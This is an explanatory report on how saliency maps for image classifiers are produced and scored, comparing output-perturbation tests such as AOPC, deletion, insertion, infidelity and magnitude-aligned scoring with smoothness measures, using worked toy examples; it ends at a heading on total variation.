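# Scoring saliency maps: output sensitivity, smoothness and multi-scale total variation

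## What saliency maps show and why they are hard to score

A saliency map is an image that scores each pixel of an input picture by its importance to a neural network's output. A doctor might use one to see which spots on a retinal scan led a network to grade eye disease as severe. An engineer might use one to check whether a network that labels a photograph "gazelle" relied on the animal or on the grass behind it. Dozens of procedures, called attribution methods, produce these maps.

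The methods often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of importance and 0 means no relation. Anyone choosing a method therefore needs a way to score the maps. Some researchers alter the regions that a map marks and measure how much the network's output changes. Others measure how smooth the map is. These two kinds of score often rank the same methods differently, partly because of how the maps are made.

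### From an output score to a map

An image classifier takes a picture $x$, as a list of pixel values, and computes a number $S_c(x)$ for every class $c$. It picks the class with the highest number. Most classifiers also convert these numbers into probabilities that add up to 1. The output score is the number for the class being explained, either before or after that conversion. The choice can matter because the probability of "dog" rises when the number for "cat" falls, even if the number for "dog" stays the same. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used the unconverted number when they synthesised pictures typical of a class. They also used the unconverted number for their saliency maps.

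Their maps start from a simple case. Suppose the output score were a weighted sum of the pixels, $S_c(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The size of each weight would then show how much its pixel counts. A deep network is nothing like a weighted sum overall, but close to one particular image a weighted sum approximates it well, and the weights of that approximation are the partial derivatives of the output score. This gives the raw gradient map:

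$$M_c(x) = \frac{\partial S_c(x)}{\partial x}$$

Each entry in the gradient is the rate at which the output score would change if that pixel value went up a little. A colour picture has three values per pixel, and therefore three entries, so Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest absolute value of the three. A single backward pass through the network, the same calculation that training uses, produces the whole map.

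Saliency maps carry information about where objects are. In a 2013 contest to draw boxes around objects, Simonyan and colleagues derived boxes from their maps with the help of a colour-segmentation step and got 46.4% of the test images wrong. The winner got 29.9% wrong, but the Simonyan group's network was trained only on image labels, without object outlines.

Gradients can fail to show which pixels a network is "looking at" when the output score has levelled off. The textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) uses that phrase for pixels with large gradients. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one input, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At $x = 2$ the gradient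 is zero, so a gradient map assigns no importance to the network's only input.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, compares the image with a baseline $x'$, a picture meant to contain no evidence for anything. For photographs the usual baseline is solid black. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the image, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each pixel's average by the distance that pixel has moved:

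$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the one-input example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. The average gradient is ½ and the distance is 2, so the importance is 1, exactly the change in the output. In general, the values in the map add up to $S_c(x) - S_c(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum, and Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of this difference.

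With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero however much the network depended on it, because its value is the same in the baseline and the image. If a network correctly recognised a black ball on a white background, the ball would be missing from its map. Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, add that an all-black picture is an odd reference point because it is unlike nearly anything in the training data. Random noise is a common alternative, but they point out that the network has never seen that either.

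SmoothGrad tackles a different complaint, the speckle that covers most gradient maps. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, make $n$ copies of the image, add fresh random noise to each, compute a map for every copy and average the maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages over nearby images, so it differs from blurring a finished map, which would average over nearby pixels. It also works with Integrated Gradients or any other gradient method. Smilkov and colleagues recommend noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and about 50 copies, beyond which they saw little change. They chose these settings by eye, and compared methods on 200 random images the same way.

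Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) uses gradients with respect to feature maps instead of pixels. Feature maps are the small grids that each layer of a convolutional network outputs, and a cell in a late feature map responds to something like an object part in one area of the picture. Grad-CAM takes the gradient of the output score with respect to the last layer's feature maps and averages it over each map to get one weight per map. It then adds the maps together using these weights, sets negative totals to zero and stretches the result to the size of the picture. For the networks in the paper, the grid was 14 by 14, so each cell covers a 16-pixel square on a picture 224 pixels wide. Stretching such a coarse grid makes a Grad-CAM map smooth, whatever the network did.

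Maps on the coarse grid can distinguish classes but miss fine detail. On a picture of a cat and a dog, Selvaraju and colleagues got clearly different Grad-CAM maps for the two animals, while Guided Backpropagation, a pixel-level method, gave nearly the same map for both. But the Grad-CAM map was too coarse to show which features, such as the animal's stripes, made the network predict "tiger cat".

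### Why gradient maps look like static

Most image classifiers consist largely of ReLU units. For any picture, some units are on (positive) and the rest are off. As long as the same units stay on, the output score is a linear function of the pixels and its gradient is constant. A slightly different picture may switch a unit on or off, which makes the gradient jump. These switches divide the space of possible pictures into small zones, each with its own gradient, and the number of zones can grow exponentially with the depth of the network. Training rewards correct labels but does not reward similar gradients in neighbouring zones.

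In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) measured how much gradients differ between neighbouring inputs. They built toy ReLU networks with scalar input and output, 200 units per layer and random weights, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifted like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs had similar gradients. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, and gradients at neighbouring inputs were almost uncorrelated.

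They also proved that the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers, so with ten layers it is about a thousandth. The gradient is a sum over all the paths through the network on which every unit is on. A typical input turns on half the units in each layer, but only a quarter are on for both of two typical inputs. Each extra layer therefore halves the share of paths that the two gradients have in common.

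This result explains less about speckle than papers on saliency maps often suggest. The analysis covers untrained networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to lessen during training. Shattering is also much milder in networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Their theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 for one 100-layer network of this kind, compared with a correlation indistinguishable from zero for a plain network of the same depth. Goh and colleagues use shattering to explain noisy maps, but both classifiers they tested, DenseNet121 and ResNet152, have skip connections. The theorem also compares gradients at two different inputs, while speckle is a difference between neighbouring pixels in one map, at one input, so applying the theorem to speckle requires a further argument.

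Smilkov and colleagues offer that step as a conjecture. If the gradient varies sharply across changes to a picture that are too small to see, its value at one exact picture is partly accidental. They checked one case by moving an image a tiny random amount, too little for a person to notice or to change the label, and found that the derivatives for a single pixel changed sharply along the way. Unlike the theorem, this is evidence from a trained classifier, but it covers only one pixel in one picture.

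Training also affects the speckle. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps from networks trained on noisy pictures. Networks trained to withstand adversarial examples (pictures altered slightly to fool them) tend to give sparser gradient maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) derives this effect for two-layer ReLU networks under a related form of training, which favours classifiers whose gradients lie along a few input directions. So a map may be clean because of the network rather than the attribution method.

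The raw gradient, including its speckle, is the exact slope of the output score at a given picture and contains no measurement error. SmoothGrad estimates the average slope over a neighbourhood of pictures. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the speckle as often "not meaningful" and averages it away. The original SmoothGrad paper more cautiously allowed that the scattered pixels might really be central to how a network decides. A cleaner map does not settle which of the two slopes better describes "what the network relied on".

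### No true map to compare with

A classifier's accuracy is easy to measure because somebody has labelled the test pictures, but nobody has the true saliency map for a prediction. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2022) note that the field also has no agreed definition of a correct explanation. Their software toolkit, *Quantus*, collects more than thirty measures of explanation quality. Researchers would like to measure faithfulness, which is how accurately a map reflects what the model did with a given input, but they can easily see only whether the map looks right.

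A saliency map can look wrong to a person and still show what the network used. *Saliency Maps*, a chapter of an online textbook, shows a photograph of a dog beside a book, which a network classified as "greyhound" with a probability of 35%. The gradient map and SmoothGrad mark the dog and some of the area around the book. Grad-CAM marks only the book. Grad-CAM may have failed, or the network may have relied on the book, in which case the odd-looking map is the faithful one. In the chapter's image of a bowl of ramen, SmoothGrad marks the eggs, the meat and the area around the chopsticks, while Grad-CAM marks an egg and the upper part of the bowl. A network could plausibly recognise a soup bowl from either set of regions.

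Comparing maps with human-drawn outlines of the object has the same problem, because a network may legitimately use the surroundings. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a cabbage butterfly in which Integrated Gradients also marks the leaf. Human judgement is also biased towards simple explanations, as Goh and colleagues observe, and a large network may not have one.

Altering the picture and measuring the change in output removes the need for a human judge, but the result can be ambiguous. If scrambling the pixels a map highlights lowers the output score, the map may have marked the right pixels, or the network may be reacting to a kind of picture that wasn't in its training data. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that separated a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from side effects of the alteration, so they turned to axioms, which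 are properties that one can prove a method has. *XAI-Units* (2025), another toolkit, tests methods in controlled settings where the tester can tell whether the method or the model is at fault, but a classifier trained on a million photographs doesn't allow that control.

Even if somebody could read a network's workings perfectly, saliency maps would still be hard to score, because "importance" has more than one meaning. *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (2022) shows this with the function $Y = \sin(X_1) + \cos(X_2)$. At the point where both inputs are zero, the slope is 1 for $X_1$ and 0 for $X_2$, so a gradient map marks $X_1$ as important. But the output at that point is 1, and all of it comes from the cosine term, so a method that divides up the output attributes it to $X_2$. Both answers are correct, but the slope is measured in output per unit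 of input and the contribution in units of output. Some of the disagreement between attribution methods is of this kind, and a score that rewards one meaning of importance will mark down a method that measures the other perfectly.

### The meanings of "sensitivity"

The literature on scoring saliency maps uses "sensitivity" for several unrelated things, including one for which higher values are better and another for which lower values are better.

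Goh and colleagues substitute random noise for the regions an attribution method marks. The further the output score then falls, the more sensitive they call the method, and higher sensitivity is better. Below, output sensitivity refers to this property, and an output test is any measure that alters parts of the input and records the change in output score. The usage dates back to at least 2013, when *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* described covering parts of a picture as a "sensitivity analysis of the classifier output".

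*On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* (Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues, 2019) defines sensitivity as how much the map changes when the input changes slightly, and lower is better. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, still reports "Max Sensitivity" in this sense. Whether higher sensitivity is better therefore depends on which definition a paper uses. The text below uses "stability" for this property, and a map that changes little has high stability.

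Sundararajan and colleagues' Sensitivity axiom has two parts. If the image and the baseline differ in only one input and produce different outputs, that input must receive a non-zero value. An input that the function does not depend on must receive zero. A method either satisfies the axiom or violates it, so there is no degree of sensitivity to measure. Raw gradients violate the first part, as the levelled-off example showed, and Integrated Gradients satisfies the axiom because completeness implies it. "The sensitivity axiom" will always mean this property.

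"Sensitivity map" is an older name for a saliency map. Smilkov and colleagues use it for the output of every attribution method they discuss, while *Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (2024) uses it for gradient maps. Below, "gradient map" means the raw gradient, and "saliency map" means the output of any attribution method, including the raw gradient.

Two rarer uses of "sensitivity" can confuse readers of the sources. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) proposes Sensitivity-n, which checks whether the summed importance of a set of pixels tracks the change in output when those pixels are set to zero. It is an output test in this report's terms. *A Note about* (2018) concerns sensitivity to the network's weights, meaning whether a map changes when random weights replace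 the learned ones. Quantus' *Tutorial ImageNet Example All Metrics* lists SensitivityN under faithfulness, Max-Sensitivity under robustness and NonSensitivity under axioms.

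## The case for testing whether highlighted regions change the output

If a saliency map marks the pixels a network relied on, altering those pixels should change the output score, and altering the rest should hardly change it. In 2015 Sebastian Bach and colleagues tested this idea by flipping pixels in images whose pixels had only two possible values. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015), by largely the same team, extended the test to colour photographs.

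Samek and colleagues use a handwritten 3 to show why an outline of the object is no substitute for testing whether the highlighted regions change the output. A map that marks the whole digit doesn't explain why the network answered "3" and not "8" or "9", even though it looks sensible. The useful evidence is the horizontal bar in the middle and the missing stroke on the left, and an outline of the digit doesn't mark the gap where that stroke would be.

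Scoring against outlines also penalises a map for marking surroundings that the network used, such as the road under a car. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, therefore argue that if a region caused the decision, removing it should change the model's decision. In one of their examples, a network given a photograph of several sheep reported a cow as well as sheep, and the map for "cow" marked the one black sheep. There was no cow to outline, but a tester could cover the black sheep and see whether the score for "cow" falls.

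### Area over the perturbation curve

Samek and colleagues divide the picture into small regions and use the map to rank them, from $r_1$ (most important) to $r_L$. They replace the regions one at a time and leave each replacement in place, so the picture $x^{(k)}$ has lost its $k$ highest-ranked regions. Plotting the output score against $k$ gives the perturbation curve. Their measure, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), is the average fall in the score:

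$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \Big[S_c\big(x^{(0)}\big) - S_c\big(x^{(k)}\big)\Big] \right\rangle$$

The angle brackets stand for an average over all test images. A good map ranks the important regions first, so the score falls early and the AOPC is high.

Take a toy network with four regions, where each letter equals 1 if the region is intact and 0 if it is gone:

$$S = 0.1 + 0.5A + 0.2B + 0.1C$$

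Region D has no effect. The intact picture scores 0.9. If a map ranks the regions A, B, C, D, the scores are 0.9, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1. The falls from 0.9 are 0, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.8, and their average is 0.56. A map that ranks the regions C, B, A, D produces falls of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.8 and 0.8, with an average of 0.40. Both maps correctly put D last, and both end at the same score. The second map has a lower average because it ranks A, the region with the largest effect, third instead of first.

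This order of removal is called most relevant first. Samek and colleagues also run the test in reverse, least relevant first, where a good map should leave the score nearly intact until the end. In the toy network, the map A, B, C, D has an average fall of 0.24 in reverse, compared with 0.56 when the most relevant regions are removed first. The map C, B, A, D has an average fall of 0.40 in both directions, so its AOPC of 0.40, which looks respectable alone, is no better than its result in reverse. Samek and colleagues used the gap between the two curves mainly to compare ways of replacing pixels. The gap is also a useful control, because replacing pixels anywhere damages a picture somewhat.

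In their main experiments, they filled squares of 9 by 9 pixels with random colours so that a region would count as relevant only if destroying it in arbitrary ways lowered the score. They replaced 100 squares, or 15.7% of each picture, and repeated the process ten times to even out the randomness. They did this for 5,040 images from each of three collections. Two configurations took about 36 hours on a 20-core workstation.

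Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) scored best on all three collections. It passes the output score backwards through the network, dividing it among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Raw gradients did badly, and on one collection, SUN397, they scored below a random ordering of the regions. Bach's paper had introduced LRP, so the team was evaluating its own method, and it compared LRP with only two others. Samek and colleagues correctly reply that the test does not use the principle behind LRP.

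They also give a reason to expect gradient maps to score worse. The test makes large changes in random directions, while a gradient describes the effect of only tiny ones. A low AOPC for a gradient map therefore shows that the slope is a poor guide to what happens when a region is removed, even though the gradient may be right about the slope.

AOPC depends on the network as well as the map. Samek and colleagues computed it at different stages of training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images, and found that it tracked the network's performance. Comparing two attribution methods by AOPC therefore only makes sense if both explain the same network.

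### Area under the perturbation curve

Goh and colleagues built their output test on the same idea but measured the area under the curve (AUPC), so lower is better. Their procedure for one map runs as follows:

1. Slide a window of 15 by 15 pixels over the map and average the absolute importance inside it. Select the 30 highest-scoring windows that do not overlap, and rank them.
2. Fill the top window of the picture with uniform random noise. Do this 50 times with fresh noise, and run the network on all 50 versions.
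3. Record the mean of the 50 output scores as the height of the curve at this step.
4. Keep the version with the median output score, and move on to the next window in that picture.
5. After 30 windows, divide each recorded mean by the output score of the original picture.

At each step, they record the mean score in the curve but carry forward the picture with the median score, so one extreme draw of noise cannot affect all the later steps. They then average the curves over 1,000 images and compute the area.

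Dividing by the original score gives every image a similar weight. A fall from 0.9 to 0.45 counts the same as a fall from 0.4 to 0.2, whereas in AOPC the confident prediction would contribute more than twice as much. The division also puts the area under the curve on a fixed scale. If the noise had no effect, the curve would stay at 1 for 30 steps and the area would be about 30. The maps that Goh and colleagues tested scored between about 19 and 25, so the networks kept well over half their original score on average, even after noise replaced the most important windows.

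Thirty windows of 225 pixels cover 6,750 pixels, about 13% of a 224 by 224 image. A map's AUPC doesn't depend on how it ranks the other 87%. The map could fill that area with speckle or leave it blank, as long as the same 30 windows ranked highest in the same order.

Many attribution methods give negative numbers to pixels that count against the class. Goh and colleagues take the absolute value in step 1, so a window of strong evidence against "dog" can rank near the top. Filling that window with noise may raise the score for "dog", and the test then penalizes the attribution method even though it correctly identified the evidence.

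The test is slow because each map needs 1,500 runs of the network. Goh and colleagues note that their smoothness measure, which needs no further runs once the map exists, is much faster.

### Deletion and insertion

Petsiuk and colleagues proposed the two output tests that later papers use most often, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts from the intact image and sets pixels to black in order of importance until the whole image is black. Insertion starts from a heavily blurred copy and restores the original pixels in the same order. The score in both tests is the area under the curve of class probability against the share of pixels changed. A good map has a low deletion score and a high insertion score.

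The two tests can disagree about a map, and a small example shows why. Suppose a picture contains two pieces of evidence, A and B, either of which is enough, and an irrelevant region C:

$$S = 0.1 + 0.8\max(A, B)$$

A photograph might contain two birds. If one saliency map ranks the photograph's regions A, B, C and another ranks them A, C, B, the second map ranks B too low.

| Order | Scores during deletion | Deletion area | Scores during insertion | Insertion area |
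|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |
| A, C, B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.77 |

The deletion test distinguishes the maps because the score stays high until both birds are removed, but the insertion test does not, since the score reaches its maximum with the first bird and stays there.

If the network instead needs both regions, so that the output is $0.1 + 0.8\min(A, B)$, deleting A alone drops the output to 0.1, and both orders get a deletion area of 0.23. Insertion now distinguishes them, with an area of 0.50 for A, B, C and 0.23 for A, C, B. Reporting only one of the two scores therefore leaves some mistakes undetected.

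On ImageNet photographs, with a ResNet50 network, Petsiuk and colleagues obtained these results:

| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Sliding window | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.123 | 0.677 |
| LIME | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | 0.108 | 0.727 |

RISE, their own method, hides random parts of the picture thousands of times and gives each pixel the average output score over the versions in which it stayed visible. That is close to what insertion measures, so its lead there is not surprising. The sliding window covers one square at a time and records the drop in the score. LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's responses when patches of the picture are missing.

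Petsiuk and colleagues report better insertion scores for ResNet50 than for an older network, VGG16, but all four methods get better deletion scores on VGG16. Their explanation, that the values are better for ResNet50 because it is the better classifier, therefore fits only the insertion scores. A network whose confidence drops easily will produce low, and therefore good, deletion scores with almost any map.

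Researchers disagree about which test to prefer. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) and *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) both favour deletion. They argue that the first few steps largely determine either score, and that those steps stay close to the real picture in deletion but to an arbitrary blank or blurred one in insertion. This matters because a map is supposed to explain the network's behaviour at the real picture.

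*Making Sense of Dependence* adds that sharp maps tend to do better on deletion and spread-out maps on insertion, since a spread-out map brings in secondary evidence sooner. The paper's preference between the tests is not impartial, because it introduces a method that comes out ahead on deletion, while RISE does well on insertion. The effect matters when comparing smooth and speckled maps, because the choice between deletion and insertion can itself favour one kind.

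Even tests that share the name "deletion" can differ. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that most studies delete every pixel, but some stop after 3.6%, 30% or 50% of them. Scores from studies that stop at different points are not comparable.

### Measures that use the numbers in a map

A perturbation curve uses only a map's ranking of pixels, but the values that many attribution methods produce are supposed to be meaningful too. If a pixel has importance 0.2, removing it should lower the network's output by 0.2. Three measures test this directly.

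Ancona and colleagues arrived at their test by comparing two explanations of how a network trained to read handwritten digits classified a zero. Integrated Gradients marked the empty middle of the zero. Occlusion-1, which removes one pixel at a time and records the drop in the output, did not. When they removed pixels in the order each map ranked them, the output changed faster with Occlusion-1 for roughly the first 20 pixels, and changed more with Integrated Gradients after that. They interpret this to mean that no single pixel in the middle matters much, but losing many of them together does.

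They turned this into a property called Sensitivity-n. A map $M$ satisfies it if, for every set $T$ of exactly $n$ pixels, the importances in the set add up to the change in output when those pixels become zero:

$$\sum_{i \in T} M_i = S_c(x) - S_c\big(x_{[T=0]}\big)$$

Occlusion-1 satisfies this property for $n = 1$ by construction. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline satisfies it when $n$ is the total number of pixels, where it is the same as completeness. Ancona and colleagues proved that none of the five methods they studied satisfies it for every $n$ unless the network behaves linearly. For example, no pair of importances works for the two birds. Removing either bird alone changes nothing, so each should have importance 0, but removing both lowers the output by 0.8, so the two importances should add up to 0.8.

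No map can be perfect, so Ancona and colleagues measure how close each one gets. For each $n$, they draw 100 random sets of $n$ pixels and compute the correlation between the summed importance of each set and the change in output, then average over about a thousand inputs. In all their experiments, the correlation for Occlusion-1 fell steadily as the sets grew, and they recommend methods such as Integrated Gradients for capturing the joint effect of many pixels. On a very shallow network that classified film reviews, all the methods gave the same answer and the correlation was nearly perfect, because the network was almost linear.

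Faithfulness correlation is nearly the same calculation with one set size. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, give the definition, which comes from earlier work by Umang Bhatt and colleagues. The tester fixes $n$ and a baseline, replaces random sets of $n$ pixels with baseline values, and computes

$$\mathrm{Corr}_{T}\Big(S_c(x) - S_c\big(x_{\setminus T}\big),\ \sum_{i \in T} M_i\Big)$$

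where $x_{\setminus T}$ is the picture with set $T$ replaced. A correlation ignores scale, so multiplying the whole map by ten changes nothing. Because every set has the same size, adding a constant to every pixel changes nothing either. What counts is whether the differences between pixels are in proportion.

Infidelity is stricter. Yeh and colleagues treat the map as a prediction of how much the output will change and measure the squared error of that prediction:

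$$\mathrm{INFD}(M) = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(I^{\top}M - [S_c(x) - S_c(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a random change that the tester subtracts from the picture, and lower scores are better. The map's values must now be correct in absolute terms.

The tester chooses which changes $I$ to draw, and this choice largely decides which map scores best. Yeh and colleagues prove that if each change nudges one pixel by a vanishingly small amount, the best possible map is the raw gradient. If the change replaces the whole picture with the baseline, the best maps are those with completeness, such as Integrated Gradients. In the two-bird example, a map that gives each bird 0 has an infidelity of 0 when the tester removes one region at a time and 0.64 when the tester removes both birds together. A map that gives each bird 0.4 has an infidelity of 0.11 when the tester removes one region at a time and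 0 when the tester removes both birds.

For photographs, Yeh and colleagues prefer to remove whole squares, since a network can fill in scattered missing pixels from their neighbours. On ImageNet, their own map scored 0.04 on this version of infidelity, against 0.24 for Integrated Gradients and 0.25 for a map based on the plain gradient. They expected this because they had designed their map to minimise that score.

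A small experiment with people gives better evidence that infidelity tracks something useful. Yeh and colleagues made pictures with a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network that relied on the image and another that relied on the caption. Sixteen people looked at maps and guessed which half the network was using:

| Map | Infidelity | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
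| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Map optimised for infidelity | 0.00 | 88% |

Participants guessed better with maps that had lower infidelity. However, accuracy in the first three rows is close to chance, so the result depends mostly on the last row. Yeh and colleagues built that row's map by removing either the left or the right half of the picture, which is exactly the distinction the participants had to make.

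### The objection that ranking is not enough

Walker, Simon and colleagues (2024), in *Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment*, object that deletion, insertion and similar curves depend only on the order in which a map ranks the pixels. Adding a constant to every value in a map preserves that order, so the tester alters the same pixels in the same sequence and gets the same curve. A map that gives the background an importance of zero and a map that gives it half of the maximum can therefore receive identical scores, although a person would read them very differently.

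Their remedy is Magnitude Aligned Scoring (MAS). It runs the usual deletion or insertion test and rescales the output scores to run between 0 and 1. Call the result at step $k$ the model response, $MR_k$. The density response, $DR_k$, is the share of the map's total importance that belongs to the pixels inserted so far, or, for deletion, to those that remain. The difference between the two is a penalty:

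$$\mathrm{MAS}_{\mathrm{ins}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} MR_k - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=0}^{N} |MR_k - DR_k|$$

The penalty is added to the deletion score, where lower is better. A map avoids the penalty if pixels with 30% of the importance account for 30% of the change in output.

The toy network with regions A, B, C and D shows how the measures differ. All four maps below rank the regions correctly. For the correlation and infidelity columns, the tester removes one region at a time.

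| Importance of A, B, C, D | AOPC | Faithfulness correlation | Infidelity | MAS penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0 (exact) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 2, 1, 0 (ten times too large) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 6.08 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 (constant added) | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (too even) | 0.56 | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

Rescaling a saliency map changes its infidelity but not its AOPC. This is a drawback of infidelity when comparing a gradient with a method that divides the output among the inputs, since their values are in different units. Yeh and colleagues say the two kinds of map should be compared separately. MAS avoids the problem by using shares.

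Walker and colleagues tested their measure on two image collections and two networks. They added constants of 5% to 50% of the maximum to the maps and measured how much each score changed. The existing curve measures did not change, as the proof requires, while the MAS scores changed by 20 to 28 on the same scale. When they instead added a little random noise, every MAS score changed more than its RISE counterpart, by margins ranging from tiny (14.7 against 14.2) to large (18.2 against 3.8). They also report that MAS ranks methods more consistently from image to image.

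These results establish that MAS reacts to the numbers in a map, but it is less clear whether it reacts in the right way. In one example, Walker and colleagues compare two maps of a warplane, a speckled one from a variant of Integrated Gradients and a clean one from Guided Backpropagation. The speckled map scores slightly higher on plain insertion (0.992 against 0.975), but after the penalty it drops to 0.809 and the clean map wins with 0.908. They present this as a correction because they consider the speckle to be noise on unimportant pixels. That is disputed, since speckle can reflect the network's real gradients. Guided Backpropagation's higher score is also a reason for doubt, because the method gave Selvaraju and colleagues nearly the same map for a cat and a dog.

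The penalty also assumes that contributions add up. In the picture with two birds, MAS insertion gives no penalty to a map that assigns all the importance to one bird, but a penalty of 0.17 to a map that gives both birds equal importance. The equal map is surely the better description of a network that can use either bird.

### Output tests in 2026

Researchers still use these tests as their standard evidence of faithfulness. In *SVD-Fusion CAM*, Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026) propose a refinement of Grad-CAM and evaluate it on brain scans and everyday photographs. They use deletion and insertion to measure faithfulness, and overlap with outlined objects to measure localisation. They also check whether the map changes when random weights replace the trained ones. They consider deletion and insertion imperfect because both create pictures the network has never seen. They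 left out average drop and average increase, two once-popular output tests, after other researchers found a flaw in them.

Shanklin and colleagues examine eight such measures, including AOPC, insertion, infidelity and faithfulness correlation, and explain why they can conflict. They construct a model with four inputs and an output of 20, and three maps of the same prediction. They score each map by its infidelity, by how far the output falls when its top two inputs disappear, and by how far it falls when only those two remain:

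| Map | Infidelity (lower is better) | Fall without the top two (higher is better) | Fall with only the top two (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 14 | 19 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 15 | 13 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 19 | 14 |

Each map scores best on one measure because the measures test different claims. Sampling error can't explain the disagreement, since the calculation has none, and neither can odd model behavior, since restoring an input never lowers the output. A map can mean that the prediction depends on the marked inputs, that the marked inputs are enough to support it, or that the map's values predict the effect of each change. A reader can't tell which is meant from the map alone.

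Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the choice of measure must depend on what people will use the explanation for. Their main example is the notice that American lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to state the principal reasons. Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for selecting those reasons, and Shanklin and colleagues show that it ranks possible notices exactly as a variant of faithfulness correlation would. They argue that the properties of the formula alone do not justify using it for that purpose.

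## The case for smoothness and how total variation measures it

A saliency map is useful only if readers can make out what it marks, and output tests do not measure this. AUPC, for example, is unaffected by speckle outside a map's 30 top-ranked windows. Goh and colleagues therefore propose smoothness as a second quality alongside output sensitivity and score attribution methods on both.

Proponents of smoothness complain that scattered bright pixels make a saliency map hard to interpret. For example, in *Smooth Deep Saliency*, Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) studied a network that outlines tumours in scans of stained tissue. A map at the pixel level marked edges and noise. A map from the last convolutional layer marked the whole tumour, which the network's output already showed. Maps from the layers in between were potentially more informative, but a checkerboard pattern dominated them.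 Once Herdt and colleagues removed the pattern, individual cell nuclei stood out, and a reader could see which cells the network was using. The evidence for this benefit consists of example images.

Judging noise by eye is also unreliable. Smilkov and colleagues found that the conversion from numbers to colours strongly affects how a map looks. A gradient map usually contains a few pixels with values far above the rest, so if the largest value sets the colour scale, the map can appear almost entirely black. Capping the extreme values makes the structure visible. Two people could therefore disagree about how noisy a map is because their plotting code differs. Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, complain that earlier work mostly assessed noise reduction by visual inspection or anecdotal examples. Using a formula at least means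 every map is measured in the same way.

The argument that smooth maps are easier to read holds whether the speckle is error or an accurate record of the gradients, but it doesn't show that a smooth map is faithful. A formula for smoothness also doesn't correct the human bias towards simplicity, because it too gives simple pictures better scores.

Myana and colleagues also propose noise as a proxy for instability, because irregular gradients cause both and noise takes less computation to measure. Measuring noise requires only the finished map, whereas measuring stability means altering each image many times and computing a new map each time. With 100 images, 50 alterations of each and 200 steps per map, measuring stability takes a million passes through the network.

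### Total variation as a penalty

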